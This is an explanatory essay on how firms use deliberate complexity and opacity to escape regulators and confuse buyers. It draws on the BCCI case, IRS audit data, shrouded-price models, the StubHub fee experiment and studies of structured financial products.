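# Deliberate complexity and opacity as a way to escape regulatory scrutiny

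## What is deliberate complexity, and how can it weaken oversight?

Deliberate complexity is complexity that a firm adds to or keeps in a product, corporate structure or document because it makes scrutiny harder. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which supervisors in several countries shut down in July 1991, is a well-documented case. It had a holding company in Luxembourg, two main operating banks and about 380 offices in nearly 70 countries, according to the BIS's *The Insolvency Liquidation of a Multinational Bank* (1992). BCCI divided its operations between two auditors, and neither had the right to audit all of them. *The BCCI Affair*, a report by Senators John Kerry and Hank Brown to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, concluded that BCCI's founder, Agha Hasan Abedi, had conceived the structure "for the specific purpose of evading regulation or control by governments".

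### Complexity and opacity

BCCI put both complexity and opacity in the way of its overseers (the regulators, tax authorities, auditors and courts responsible for checking a firm). Complexity is the amount of work a competent reader needs to understand something, while opacity is the absence of necessary information, which more work cannot supply. BCCI's layers of holding companies and affiliates were complex, but a patient accountant with all the records could in principle have traced them. Each auditor also faced opacity because its remit covered only part of the books.

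The bank's supervisors were in much the same position. Luxembourg did not supervise the group as a whole because BCCI did no banking business there. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Regulators* recounts that the Cayman Islands did not regulate the banks they licensed and that the Bank of England regarded BCCI as foreign. Commenting on the official British inquiry, The Independent found each official decision understandable on its own, but found it astounding that no regulator had looked at the whole.

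Withholding required information is usually an offence, but a company that supplies it in a form nobody can understand often commits no offence and may have met all its disclosure duties. In *Incomprehensibility and the Law* (The Regulatory Review, 2020), Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, calls this a "comprehension asymmetry", where both sides have the information but only one can make sense of it. Her examples include chemical manufacturers that inundate regulators with poor studies and companies that bury a damaging fact in superfluous filings.

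Complexity affects consumers, investors and overseers differently. Consumers have little time, and little at stake in any one purchase, so a phone company can disclose its service fees in a convoluted contract and expect few customers to work them out. Investors have more at stake. They can hire analysts, and they can refuse to buy what they cannot value, or pay less for it. Unlike the other two groups, overseers can often compel a firm to produce documents, but they have limited staff to handle their caseload.

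Money alone does not remove that limit. Weber (2012), in *Structural Regulation as Antidote to Complexity Capture*, describes a widening gap between what financial regulators can know and what they need to know to do their jobs. Regulators fill it by asking the industry to explain itself, and end up depending on the firms they supervise. Weber calls this "complexity capture" and argues that it affects honest officials as well as corruptible ones. (Weber reserves "complex" for systems whose parts interact unpredictably, and calls the rest merely complicated. Measured by the reader's work, both count.)

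### When is a case worth examining?

A small model shows how the reader's work can protect a firm even from an overseer with full legal powers. Suppose the overseer opens a case only when

chance of finding a breach × value of finding it > cost of looking.

With a 10% chance and a value of 500, the left-hand side is 50. The overseer looks if looking costs 10 but not if it costs 60, although the breach is equally likely and serious in both cases. The firm can therefore avoid scrutiny by raising the cost of looking above 50, even if the breach remains detectable.

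The production cost is what a firm pays to create something complex, and the comprehension cost is what someone else pays to understand it. The firm also knows whether there is a breach, but the overseer does not. A guilty firm that would lose 500 if examined would pay up to 500 to avoid the examination. The overseer, who sees only a 10% chance of a breach, will spend at most 50 on examining the firm. Deliberate complexity can therefore be worthwhile for the firm even when it is expensive to produce, and AI may make it cheap.

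Complexity can backfire on the firm because the overseer can see it. At a cost of 60, the overseer needs only a 12% chance of success to break even, so a structure odd enough to raise suspicion from 10% to 13% gives the overseer a reason to investigate. Deliberate complexity should therefore work best where honest firms are complicated too.

Most overseers have a fixed number of hours, so they can't pursue every case up to the break-even point. An overseer with 1,000 hours can examine 100 cases that take 10 hours each, or 10 cases that take 100. If it ranks cases by expected return per hour, a case worth 50 yields 5 per hour if it takes 10 hours but only 0.5 if it takes 100, so the overseer will leave the complicated case until later. If it examines that case anyway, ten simple cases go unexamined, and one firm's complexity has protected other firms from scrutiny.

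Real budgets are tighter than that. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2023), a review by the US Congress's audit office, examines Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits of large partnerships, meaning those with at least $100 million in assets and 100 partners. An average audit took 345 examiner hours, so 1,000 hours would cover fewer than three. The share of these partnerships with 20 or more tiers of ownership rose from 1.2% in 2002 to 31.1% in 2019, while the audit rate fell from 1.4% in 2007 to 0.3% in 2019. Complexity cannot explain all of the fall, because IRS officials attributed it to budget cuts and the number of large partnerships had more than doubled. It is also unclear what the audits missed, since almost 81% of them changed nothing on the return, which may mean that the return was right or that the examiners ran out of time.

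In a later, clearer case, the IRS wrote in October 2023 to 483 partnerships whose balance sheets contained a discrepancy. It got no answer from 163 and rejected the answers of another 182, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax. The IRS then examined none of the 483, because it wanted the staff for higher-priority work and the three-year limit for assessing the returns was approaching. It had caused some of the delay itself by reviewing the replies twice, one review after the other, but it also lacked the resources to examine returns it had already identified as suspicious.

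The model so far treats the cost of looking as the firm's only lever. A firm can also lower the chance that an inspector who does look will find anything. Heyes (1994), in *Environmental Enforcement When 'Inspectability' Is Endogenous*, calls this "investing in uninspectability". A polluting factory might add clean, redundant areas for inspectors to sample, or buy surrounding land so that sensors outside the fence work less well. In Heyes's model the firm chooses how much to spend on preventing violations and how much on concealment, and it weighs both against an expected penalty:

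chance of a violation × chance of inspection × chance the inspection uncovers it × fine.

More thorough inspections make concealment less effective, so the firm conceals less and takes more care. More frequent inspections or larger fines raise the expected penalty for violations, but they also make concealment more valuable, so the firm may hide more and take less care. More frequent inspections reliably help only if each additional unit of concealment reduces the chance of detection by a smaller percentage than the one before. Heyes sees no general reason to expect this, and recommends fewer but more thorough inspections than standard theory does.

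### Some financial terms

Much of the evidence on deliberate complexity comes from finance. A balance sheet lists what a company owns (its assets) and what it owes (its liabilities) on a given day. The difference belongs to the owners. In a bank, this difference is the core of what regulators call capital, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators require a minimum amount of capital, usually a percentage of assets weighted by risk. If the minimum is 8% of loans, a bank with $100 of loans, $92 of deposits and $8 of capital cannot lend more without raising more capital.

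However, it can sell 50 of those loans for cash to a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a legally separate entity with a single task, which borrows from investors to pay for them. If accountants accept the sale, the loans are now off-balance-sheet, and the bank's capital requirement drops from 8 to 4. But the bank still bears the risk if it has promised to cover the SPV's losses, or would feel obliged to. The US energy company Enron made such arrangements notorious. Several parties often deal with the same SPV, and *Special Purpose Entities* (2007), a paper by IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, notes that it can be hard to determine whose accounts the SPV belongs in.

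Securitisation means pooling loans or other assets and selling claims on the payments they produce. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a securitisation that ranks those claims. If a pool is worth 100 and the lowest-ranked claims are worth 10, the holders of those claims lose all 10 before other investors lose anything.

### Where complexity comes from

None of these devices is suspect in itself. The Joint Forum's *Report on Special Purpose Entities* (2009), written by international supervisors of banks, insurers and securities markets, makes this point about SPVs, even though it appeared during a financial crisis that SPVs had helped worsen. Complexity has four main sources, and one vehicle can combine all four.

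A complex structure may serve a real need. A special purpose vehicle (SPV) isolates its assets from the sponsor's creditors if the sponsor goes bankrupt, which reassures the investors who lend to it. Small lenders can also pool their loans in an SPV to raise money more cheaply. IRS officials told GAO that businesses choose partnerships partly because the partners can agree flexibly on ownership.

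Complexity may be a response to complex rules. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026) describes firms that have to search statutes, agency rules, guidance and standards to learn what applies to them, and then resolve the exceptions and conflicts. A firm that complies faithfully may well end up with a complicated product. Disclosure duties have a similar effect. The Regulatory Review essay points out that well-meaning companies include too much detail and leave the reader to sort it out.

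A firm may also add complexity to avoid a rule. Lawyers call it creative compliance when someone arranges a transaction to fit a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. The Joint Forum found that some sponsors used SPVs to improve their reported capital ratios, and some investors may have bought SPV securities to avoid limits on how much risk they could hold. A firm that does this can sometimes show the regulator every document and still win on the wording. Courts and tax authorities can respond by applying the principle of substance over form, which means judging a transaction by its economic effect rather than its legal form.

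Or the firm has something to hide, as BCCI did, and then a complete reading of the documents would be fatal to it.

Complexity created to hide something is deliberate by definition, and getting around a rule often involves deliberate complexity too. Complexity that arose innocently can also become deliberate. A corporate group that has grown tangled through years of mergers may notice that examiners keep away, and decide for that reason not to simplify its structure.

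### Four tests of intent

If a structure confuses outsiders, that is weak evidence that it was meant to, because it can also confuse the firm that built it. Market participants told the Joint Forum that some senior managers did not know the full extent of their own firms' obligations to SPVs until markets seized up in 2007. An investigator therefore needs other evidence to show intent, and four kinds can provide it.

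The most direct evidence that complexity is deliberate is a memo, email or testimony in which someone explains what it is for. The findings on BCCI, for example, rest on the bank's records and on what its former officials told investigators. Such evidence is strong but rare. It tends to surface after a collapse or a lawsuit, when someone has the power to demand the files, so failed firms are overrepresented among the documented cases.

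The next best evidence of deliberate complexity is a structure that costs more to run than a simple one and brings no other advantage, because the firm was then most likely paying to make it hard to understand. BCCI's divided audit fits this pattern. The weakness of this test is that an outsider can easily overlook a tax saving or a legal protection that would justify the expense.

Researchers with data on many firms can test whether complexity rises when firms have more to hide or when their readers are less able to scrutinize them. They need to compare firms that differ in what they have to hide but are otherwise alike, because good firms also have reasons to be complicated, and a complicated product or filing proves little by itself. Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco (2021), in *The Good, the Bad and the Complex*, model a seller who chooses a product's quality and complexity separately, and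 a buyer who can learn about quality only imperfectly. When the buyer is already inclined to accept, even the seller of a good product gains by complicating it, since a closer look might wrongly suggest that the product is bad. When the buyer is inclined to refuse, the seller of a bad product may simplify it in the hope that the buyer will mistake it for a good one. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* presents a model in which company managers issue complex disclosures after very good news as well as very bad.

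The remaining test is whether a firm simplifies its structure when the rules or the level of scrutiny change. If a firm unwinds a structure soon after a new rule removes its advantage, that advantage was probably the structure's main purpose. Changes to US accounting rules that took effect in 2010 allowed such a test, because they made off-balance-sheet treatment much harder to get for certain SPVs. But a firm that was only following complicated rules will also simplify when the rules become simpler. A change in scrutiny alone is a better test because, in Heyes's model, more thorough inspections reduce what a firm gains from concealment and leave the structure's other benefits unchanged.

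## Why do hidden prices survive competition?

A shrouded price is a fee or charge that the seller leaves out of the price buyers compare. Economists usually expect competition to expose it. If a hotel hides its parking charge, a rival could advertise that fact and win guests by quoting a full price. Careful buyers should also assume that an unquoted price is high. Any firm whose fee is lower than buyers assume then has a reason to publish it, until only the highest fees stay hidden.

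Yet hidden prices are common. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) cites a survey in which only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine, although the ink costs ten times as much as the printer over the printer's life. On Hewlett-Packard's website, the printing cost took more clicks to reach than any other information about the printer. Making it easier to find would have cost almost nothing, which suggests that the company hid it deliberately.

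### The curse of debiasing

Gabaix and Laibson built a model to explain why competition doesn't eliminate hidden prices. Each firm sells a basic product and an add-on, sets a price for each, and decides whether to advertise the add-on price or hide it. Advertising is free, so its cost can't deter a firm from revealing the price. The add-on price has a ceiling, above which it would drive customers away or prompt complaints or legal intervention. Some customers are unaware and ignore the add-on when choosing a firm unless an advertisement draws their attention to it. The rest are alert. They expect a hidden price to be at the ceiling, and with some effort they can arrange in advance not to need the add-on. If any firm advertises its add-on price, some unaware customers notice and then behave like alert ones towards every firm.

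Suppose a hotel room costs 100 to supply. Add-ons such as parking and phone calls cost the hotel nothing and sell for 40, which is the ceiling. An alert guest avoids them with effort worth 10, perhaps by taking a taxi instead of renting a car. If half the guests are unaware, the hotel earns an average of 20 per guest from add-ons, and competition forces it to pass that on in a cheaper room:

room price = cost of the room − share of unaware guests × add-on price = 100 − 0.5 × 40 = 80.

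(This assumes perfect competition. Otherwise each hotel adds a profit margin.) An honest hotel that gives its add-ons away has to charge 100, so guests face these total costs:

| | Hotel with the hidden fee | Honest hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware guest | 80 + 40 = 120 | 100 |
| Alert guest | 80 + 10 = 90 | 100 |

Unaware guests would be better off at the honest hotel, but they compare 100 with 80 and book the other one. The honest hotel might run an advertisement explaining the trick. A guest who understands it could save 20 by switching hotels, but would save 30 by staying with the hotel that hides its fee and avoiding the add-ons. The advertisement helps the guest, costs the rival 40 in lost add-on sales, and brings the honest hotel no business. Charging 90 for the room and an advertised 10 for the add-ons would not help either, because the total is still 100.

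Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". The hotel with the hidden fee has no reason to educate its guests, since it makes 20 on each unaware guest and loses 20 on each alert one. It also cannot get rid of the alert guests, because it cannot tell them from the unaware ones when they book, and a higher room price would drive both away.

Hiding the fee survives in this model only if

share of unaware customers > cost of avoiding the add-on ÷ price of the add-on.

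Here the threshold is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. If only 20% of guests were unaware, the room price would be 92. Avoiding the add-on would take an alert guest effort worth 10, for a total of 102, so that guest would choose the honest hotel at 100. The threshold rises when the add-on is harder to avoid. If avoiding it took effort worth 30, the alert guest's total would be 110 even with half the guests unaware, and hiding the fee would fail.

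In the original example, most of the harm is a transfer from unaware guests to alert ones, who end up 30 better off. Competition keeps hotels from earning extra profit from the fee. The only waste is the effort alert guests put into avoiding services that cost nothing to provide, which averages 5 per guest.

Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that customers learn, paying fewer add-on fees the longer they have been with a bank. But new customers keep arriving, old ones forget, and firms invent new fees. Gabaix and Laibson suspect that each fee starts out hidden and expensive, then becomes better known and cheaper with time. That would explain why there are still hidden fees even if no single fee stays hidden.

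### Prices that are disclosed but hard to compare

The hotel's fee is opaque because guests can't find it when they book. A firm can also disclose everything but make the price hard to work out. Carlin (2009), in *Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets*, models firms that sell the same product and choose how complicated to make their prices. The more complicated the prices, the fewer buyers know which firm is cheapest. Informed buyers go to that firm, and the other buyers in effect pick at random.

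Suppose two firms, each with a cost of 100 per sale, compete for 1,000 buyers. One charges 110 and the other charges 130. If 80% of buyers are informed and choose the cheaper firm, the expensive firm gets half of the remaining 200 and earns 3,000. If complicated pricing cuts the informed share to 40%, it gets half of the remaining 600 and earns 9,000. The cheaper firm's profit falls from 9,000 to 7,000, which gives it a reason to raise its own price. Unlike the hotels, these firms keep the profit they gain from confusion.

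More competition leads firms to add complexity in Carlin's model, because firms with more rivals depend more on uninformed buyers, who can't tell which firm is cheapest. For example, any given rival undercuts a firm in the middle of the price range half the time. Against one rival, that firm has a 1 in 2 chance of being the cheapest and winning the informed buyers. Against nine, the chance is 1 in 512. Its share of the uninformed buyers falls much less, from a half to a tenth.

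In some models, hidden prices survive competition even though buyers make no mistakes. *Nested search* (2026) distinguishes theories that trace late fees to buyers' biases from theories in which buyers are fully rational but comparing prices takes time. Ellison and Wolitzky take the second approach in *A Search Cost Model of Obfuscation*. In one version of their model, each extra minute of shopping is more tiresome than the last, so a shopper who has spent twenty minutes working out one firm's price is less willing to start on another's. A firm can therefore keep customers by making its price slow to work out. Gabaix and Laibson had objected that rational shoppers would be suspicious of a firm that deliberately did this. Ellison and Wolitzky avoid the objection by assuming that shoppers can't observe in advance how difficult a firm's price will be to work out.

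A warning can help a buyer who has forgotten about a fee, but it does little for one who knows that fees exist and finds them too much trouble to add up.

Researchers can rarely tell from field data how much harm complicated pricing does, because complicated prices often come with complicated products, such as the structured investments that banks sell to the public. In a laboratory, they can hold the product fixed. In the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Effects of Price Complexity on Market Outcomes* (2024), people traded in simple markets where sellers could state one price or split it into as many as 8 or 16 parts. Buyers made more mistakes and paid higher prices when sellers could split the price.

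### Computer parts on Pricewatch

Pricewatch, a website that ranked computer-parts retailers by price, looked like a bad place to hide prices. *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet* (Ellison and Ellison, 2009) combined a year of hourly Pricewatch listings from 2000 and 2001 with sales records from a retailer that ran two of the listed sites. Buyers of the lowest-quality memory modules responded very strongly to price. A site that slipped from first place to seventh lost 83% of its sales, and in one category a 1% price rise cut sales by about 25%.

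Retailers responded by making the listed price less informative. Pricewatch originally ranked items without shipping, and listing a memory module at $1 and adding $40 for shipping at checkout became common. Pricewatch then required retailers to offer standard shipping for no more than $11. Some left the shipping column blank, and one announced that standard orders got lower priority and might take two weeks to arrive. Pricewatch eventually ranked products by the total including shipping, which seemed to work, though only for customers content with the slowest delivery. Retailers also used other tactics, such as charging 20% on returned goods or offering the listed price only by telephone.

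The most popular tactic was to advertise a deliberately poor product very cheaply and then sell the customer something better. One retailer preselected several upgrades on its order page, and a buyer who wanted the advertised deal had to find and untick them. The cheap product also drew in customers who bought better ones. A site that fell from first to seventh in the ranking for low-quality modules lost 66% of its sales of medium-quality modules, even if their price hadn't changed. The retailer sold its cheapest modules at roughly cost and made about 16% on the medium-quality ones and 25% or more on the best. Its average markup was about 12%, whereas customers this sensitive to price would normally have held it to between 3% and 6%.

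Hidden prices survived partly because price cuts attracted bargain hunters, who seldom upgrade, so retailers had less to gain from undercutting each other. When one of the retailer's sites ranked first for the larger modules, 63% of the modules it sold were low-quality, compared with 35% when it ranked tenth.

An honest retailer was in much the same position as the honest hotel. If it listed a decent module on fair terms at a fair price, it would appear below dozens of cheaper offers that few buyers wanted. Ellison and Ellison could not measure how price-sensitive customers would have been without the obfuscation, and their sales figures come from a single retailer. They had the impression that many sites were confusing on purpose, but even a retailer that only wanted to stay visible would have had to copy the tactic.

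Ellison and Ellison also found that software could be easier to fool than people. Yahoo's shopping search collected prices automatically from merchants' pages. In their 2001 search for a memory module, the five cheapest results came from merchants that had got the search engine to read their price as zero. A human visitor could immediately see the real price, which was 50% to 100% higher than on Pricewatch.

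### What a late fee earned StubHub

The best measurement of how much a seller gains by hiding a fee comes from StubHub, a website where people resell event tickets. From January 2014, StubHub quoted prices with all fees included. For about ten days in August 2015, it randomly assigned half of its US visitors to a version that hid its fee, roughly 15% of the ticket price, until the checkout page. Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) analysed the results, which covered several million users, in *Price Salience and Product Choice*.

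Visitors who saw the fee late were 14.1% more likely to buy a ticket than those who saw the full price from the start, and StubHub's revenue from them was almost 21% higher. Those who bought also chose better seats and spent 5.4% more than buyers in the other group, which accounts for at least 28% of the extra revenue. The true share is probably higher, because the late fee also drew in some buyers who chose cheap seats and lowered the average.

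The click data show how this happened. Compared with the other group, visitors in the late-fee group were 19% more likely to select a ticket but 45% less likely to complete the purchase at the checkout, where the full price appeared. Many people therefore noticed the fee and left, but too few to offset the larger number who had reached the checkout. Fewer than a quarter went back to look for something cheaper.

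Experience gave buyers only limited protection. Among visitors who had been to the site at least ten times before, showing the fee late still raised revenue by 15%. These people had probably seen the fee before, so forgetting can't fully explain the increase. Having to work out the fee for each ticket may be part of the reason, since visitors who were shown the fee late were 56% more likely to open several listings. That fits the theories in which comparison takes effort even for buyers who know what to expect.

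The experiment doesn't test the curse of debiasing. Nobody could avoid StubHub's fee, so alert buyers had no bargain to protect, and both groups were using the same website. StubHub had been in roughly the honest hotel's position, quoting full prices in an industry where Ticketmaster and others add fees at the end. On September 1, the day after the experiment finished, it switched the whole site to showing fees only at the end. Because StubHub had already measured what hiding the fee would earn, the switch is unusually good evidence of intent.

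In another experiment, in 2012, StubHub showed full prices for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer games, at a time when it normally added fees late. Visitors were about 12% less likely to buy tickets for those games, although with so few games the difference could be chance (p = 0.076). Blake and colleagues also discuss a contrary result from a German cinema chain that hid its surcharge for 3D films until checkout. More of its 34,000 customers began a purchase, but more also abandoned it, and the two effects cancelled out. The researchers in that study argued that late fees have little effect when customers can easily back out. But StubHub's customers could easily back out too, so the difference remains unexplained.

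### Newer evidence from Airbnb and AI shoppers

Showing fees early had a mixed effect on prices at Airbnb, the short-term rental platform. Under pressure from the European Commission, Airbnb began in January 2019 to include cleaning fees in the prices it showed to users with EU internet addresses. *Cleanin' It Up* (Tran, Madio and colleagues, 2026) tracks London listings before and after the change. Hosts with many EU guests cut their cleaning fees by only 1% to 1.5% relative to other hosts. Listings that now looked cheaper beside their neighbours, often because they charged no cleaning fee, raised their prices by 6% to 7%.

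Tran and colleagues conclude that some hosts, especially amateurs, had been ignoring their competitors' hidden fees, just as guests had. Once these hosts saw what others charged in full, they realised they could charge more. New York hosts, whose fees stayed hidden, made no similar change. Guests who had been booking the cheap, simple listings therefore lost out. The disclosure was still useful because it let guests compare totals, but showing full prices to buyers also shows them to competing sellers.

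An AI agent that reads every contract and does the arithmetic ought to be harder to confuse than a person. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) tested language models as buyers in a simulated market with two subscription sellers. Each seller chose one of three markups and one of three ways to describe its charges: stating them directly, reordering the clauses, or quoting annual and per-100-unit amounts that the buyer had to convert. For a given markup, all three descriptions were complete and implied the same payment, so the sellers could use complexity but not opacity.

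Ning compared a buyer that had a calculator with one that received a verified total for each offer. On a fixed set of offers, the buyer with the calculator picked the best option 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the buyer with verified totals. Ning then worked out which prices and descriptions profit-seeking sellers would choose against each buyer. In the worst case for consumers, the buyer with verified totals kept a surplus of 53 units, while the one with the calculator kept 33. Where a buyer makes mistakes matters more than how often, because a few errors at highly profitable prices can be enough to encourage sellers to charge those prices.

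The advantage of verified totals could disappear or reverse. It ranged from −13 to +34 when Ning resampled the market scenarios and solved for the sellers' choices again. The market is also artificial, and nobody in it had to pay to verify the totals. Still, the experiment gives a reason to doubt that a buyer's accuracy on existing prices will predict how well that buyer does once sellers adapt to it.

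### When hiding fails

The hotel model implies that hiding a fee should fail when few customers are unaware of it or when avoiding it is nearly as burdensome as paying it. Other forces also work against hidden fees. Gabaix and Laibson point to consumer magazines, which can educate buyers without competing for their business, though they may lack money or have reasons to give bad advice. Firms with different add-ons may also advertise them to attract customers who want those features.

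Buyers can also protect themselves by considering only the offers that are easiest to compare. Gaudeul and Sugden (2009) model such shoppers in *Spurious complexity and common standards in markets for consumer goods*. In their model, a firm that uses its own pricing format loses these shoppers' business, so firms have a reason to adopt a common standard. This works against the effect that Carlin describes, and which effect is stronger presumably depends on how many shoppers choose this way and whether a standard exists for them to favour.

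A platform can impose such a standard on all its sellers, as Pricewatch did with shipping, but it may prefer not to if it earns more when buyers spend more. Johnen and Somogyi's *Deceptive Features on Platforms* treats revealing or hiding sellers' extra fees as a strategic choice for the platform.

### From confused customers to regulators

A fee can mislead customers and still be easy for a regulator to find. StubHub's fee appeared at checkout, so an inspector could have found it in minutes. Canada's Competition Bureau fined Ticketmaster $4 million in June 2019 for fees that misled buyers, plus $500,000 towards the cost of the investigation, according to *Massive experiment shows why ticket sellers hit you with last-second fees* (2021), an article from the University of California, Berkeley. The attorney general of Washington, D.C. sued StubHub over hidden fees in 2024, according to deceptive.design,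 a website about manipulative design. The authorities in these cases had to win a legal argument, but they didn't have to decipher a complex document. The legal argument is simpler where the law requires sellers to quote all-in prices.

A hidden price can still make enforcement harder because overseers rely partly on complaints to know where to look. Customers who never notice a fee won't report it, and in the hotel example the guests who do notice benefit from it. Fewer complaints may in turn allow a higher fee, since the risk of complaints and legal action helps set the ceiling on the add-on price. If the ceiling rose from 40 to 60, the room price would fall to 70 and unaware guests would pay 130 instead of 120. Hiding the fee would also be easier to sustain, since only 17% of guests would need to be unaware instead of 25%.

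Complicated prices hinder oversight more directly when a rule limits the total a firm may charge. Printing can be summarized by the cost of ink per page, but Gabaix and Laibson note that a bank account has too many possible fees for any single number to summarize. An inspector who wants to know what customers really pay needs the records of many customers to find out how often each fee applies and to whom. A price structure that confuses buyers can therefore also make the inspector's job harder.

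Personalised prices could make pricing more opaque still. Ellison and Ellison mentioned them in 2009 as a form of obfuscation that deserved study. If a seller's software quotes each customer a different price, an inspector who visits the website sees only the price quoted to them. To check whether the seller overcharges a particular group, the inspector would need the seller's records of what it quoted to everyone else.

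## Are complex financial products designed to confuse investors?

People who buy a complex investment usually know its price but can't work out what it is worth. European banks have sold households more than €2 trillion of retail structured products since the late 1990s, according to *Catering to investors through product complexity* (Célérier and Vallée, 2016). The return on these investments follows a formula that the bank fixes in advance, usually based on a stock index or individual shares.

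### A formula with an 8% headline

Fixeo, which the French bank Crédit Agricole sold in 2010, had a formula based on the Euro Stoxx 50, an index of large eurozone companies. An investor who put in €1,000 would receive one of these amounts:

| Level of the index | Payment |
|---|---|
| At or above its starting level after 18 months | €1,120, and the product ends |
| Otherwise, at or above its starting level after three years | €1,240 |
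| Otherwise, down by no more than 40% after three years | €1,000 |
| Otherwise | €1,000 reduced by the percentage fall in the index |

The headline rate is the annual return in the best case, here 8%. Banks build much of their marketing around it, and Commerzbank named one product "6.2% Reverse Exchangeable Total".

The heavy losses start abruptly. If the index finishes 40% down, the investor gets the full €1,000 back, but if it finishes 41% down, the investor gets €590. In effect, the investor has sold the bank insurance against a crash, and the high headline rate is partly the premium. (Traders would say that the investor has sold a put option, a contract whose seller bears the loss if a price falls below a set level.)

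Whether the premium is high enough depends on the odds. Suppose the investor has a 50% chance of receiving €1,120, a 10% chance of €1,240, a 30% chance of €1,000, and a 10% chance of a crash that leaves €500 on average. The expected payment is €1,034. If the chance of a crash is instead 15% and the chance of receiving €1,000 is 25%, the expected payment falls to €1,009, which is a poor reward for up to three years of risk. Few households could tell which set of odds is more realistic.

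The formula is complex, but the investor can read all of it. The bank's profit is opaque because the bank charges more for the product than it would cost to reproduce the payments in financial markets, and does not list this markup among its fees.

### What 55,000 formulas have in common

Célérier and Vallée analysed about 55,000 products that banks in 16 European countries issued between 2002 and 2010. They used descriptions that a data company had written in a standard style, so a bank's own wordiness couldn't distort the results. Software counted the features in each formula and the number of scenarios (by looking for words such as "if" and "otherwise"), and measured the length of the description. Fixeo had three features (the average was 2.5), four scenarios and a 636-character description. Complexity rose by more than 15% over the period and barely fell during the financial crisis.

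More complex products had higher advertised returns. Célérier and Vallée found that each extra feature was associated with a headline rate 0.29 percentage points higher, after controlling for differences between banks, countries, years and types of product. Complex products were also more likely to expose investors to a total loss, which was possible with 29% of all the products studied.

Banks used these formulas most when ordinary savings paid little. When the market interest rate was 1 percentage point lower, the headline rate exceeded it by an extra 0.64 points, which made up for about two-thirds of the fall. To offer this, banks used more complex formulas that more often exposed investors to a total loss. The link between low rates and complexity was stronger in countries where interest rates had been high before the euro, perhaps because savers there were used to better returns.

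Célérier and Vallée estimated the fair value of 141 products based on the Euro Stoxx 50 to find out what the banks earned. The average hidden markup was 0.76% a year, or about 3.8% on a five-year product, and each extra feature added 0.34 percentage points a year. The disclosed fees did not rise with complexity. Matured products whose final payment was known returned an average of 2% a year, 1.7 percentage points less than a risk-free investment would have paid. Those years included the financial crisis, but the more complex products did worse even after Célérier and Vallée controlled for exposure to total loss.

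Savings banks, whose customers are mainly rural or on low and middle incomes, sold products that were more complex than those of commercial banks. Célérier and Vallée find this hard to reconcile with the innocent explanation that complicated formulas suit households' differing appetites for risk, because savings bank customers would then need unusually elaborate risk preferences. Private banks, which serve the rich, complicate the pattern because their products also had more features than those of commercial banks, but only savings banks stood out on the number of scenarios.

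### Products that lose to simpler ones

A high markup doesn't prove that a product is bad for its buyer, because the buyer may have a use for it that researchers can't see. *Engineering Lemons*, a study that Vokata (2022) submitted in a comment on *Regulatory Notice 22-08*, largely avoids this problem. It covers 28,383 "yield enhancement" products issued in the United States between 2006 and 2015. Like Fixeo, these products combine a high advertised return with the sale of crash insurance. The study compares them with options that anyone can trade on an exchange.

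One three-month product was linked to JPMorgan Chase shares and paid interest at an annual rate of 11.5%. The investor got the full principal back unless the share price fell more than 25% at some point during the three months, in which case the investor bore any loss remaining at the end. Vokata estimated that the product would have earned less than 1% on average before costs, and that the issuer's margin was more than 5%. An investor could instead have lent the money at the risk-free rate and traded two put options, earning interest at an annual rate of 26.7% with less risk.

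Vokata looked for similar combinations for about 17,000 of the products and found that 30% to 45% of these products were worse than the listed options whatever happened to the share price. No taste for risk can justify buying such a product over the alternative, and Vokata found that trading costs, taxes and minimum investments didn't explain the gap. Any buyers who didn't know how to trade options could have kept their money in cash, and the average product was expected to lose money.

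A product that cost $1,000 was worth about $964 on average. Because most of these products lasted a year or less, the bank's margin amounts to 5.7% a year when weighted by sales, or 7.2% when every product counts equally. Investors lost about 3.5% a year on average, and they lost money even on products issued in 2011, 2014 and 2015, when the stock market rose. The European products had much lower hidden markups per year, partly because they spread the bank's margin over a longer term (4.2 years on average).

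Henderson and Pearson (2011), in *The dark side of financial innovation*, had already found a similar problem on a smaller scale. They examined 64 issues of SPARQS, an American product that an earlier draft (Henderson and Pearson, 2009) identified as the most popular listed product of its kind. They estimated that investors paid almost 8% more than fair value, enough to push the average expected return slightly below zero. SPARQS offered no tax advantage, was no easier to sell, and had no other benefit they could find that would lead an informed investor to buy it.

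### Mortgage securities sold to professionals

The main buyers of securitised mortgages were large institutions, not households, which might be expected to struggle with option pricing. *Complexity in Structured Finance* (Ghent, Torous and Valkanov, 2016) studied US securities from 1999 to 2007 whose payments came mostly from subprime mortgages (loans to risky borrowers). Each deal divided the payments among ranked securities, with the safest usually rated AAA, the top grade. The average deal had 16 securities and a 147-page prospectus supplement, the document that describes the deal. The most complex had 68 securities and a supplement of almost 400 pages.

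Ghent and colleagues combined five measures into a complexity index: the number of securities, the number of separate loan groups, the length of the document, and the lengths of its sections on the loans and on who gets paid when. By August 2013, 37% of the AAA securities had defaulted, including those that lost any principal or were downgraded to near-default. AAA securities from deals one standard deviation more complex than average had a default rate 6.2 percentage points higher, a relative increase of 17% (18% in the published version, Ghent, Torous and Valkanov 2019). Investors did not demand extra interest for this risk.

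*Complexity and Loan Performance* (Furfine, 2014) examined about 40,000 commercial mortgages in 334 deals and found that loans in more complex deals performed worse. Neither the price of the securities nor the share of risk that the deal's makers kept reflected this. These results are hard to interpret on their own, because issuers may need complex structures to make safe securities out of bad loans. Complex deals would then contain worse loans even if nobody was trying to confuse investors. Investors also own the securities rather than the loans, so a well-designed structure could have protected them.

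Ghent and colleagues examined the securities and found that the protection failed. Among deals whose loans had performed equally badly, a one-standard-deviation increase in complexity raised the AAA default rate by 6.1 percentage points, almost as much as before accounting for loan performance. Weak loans therefore can't explain most of the increase.

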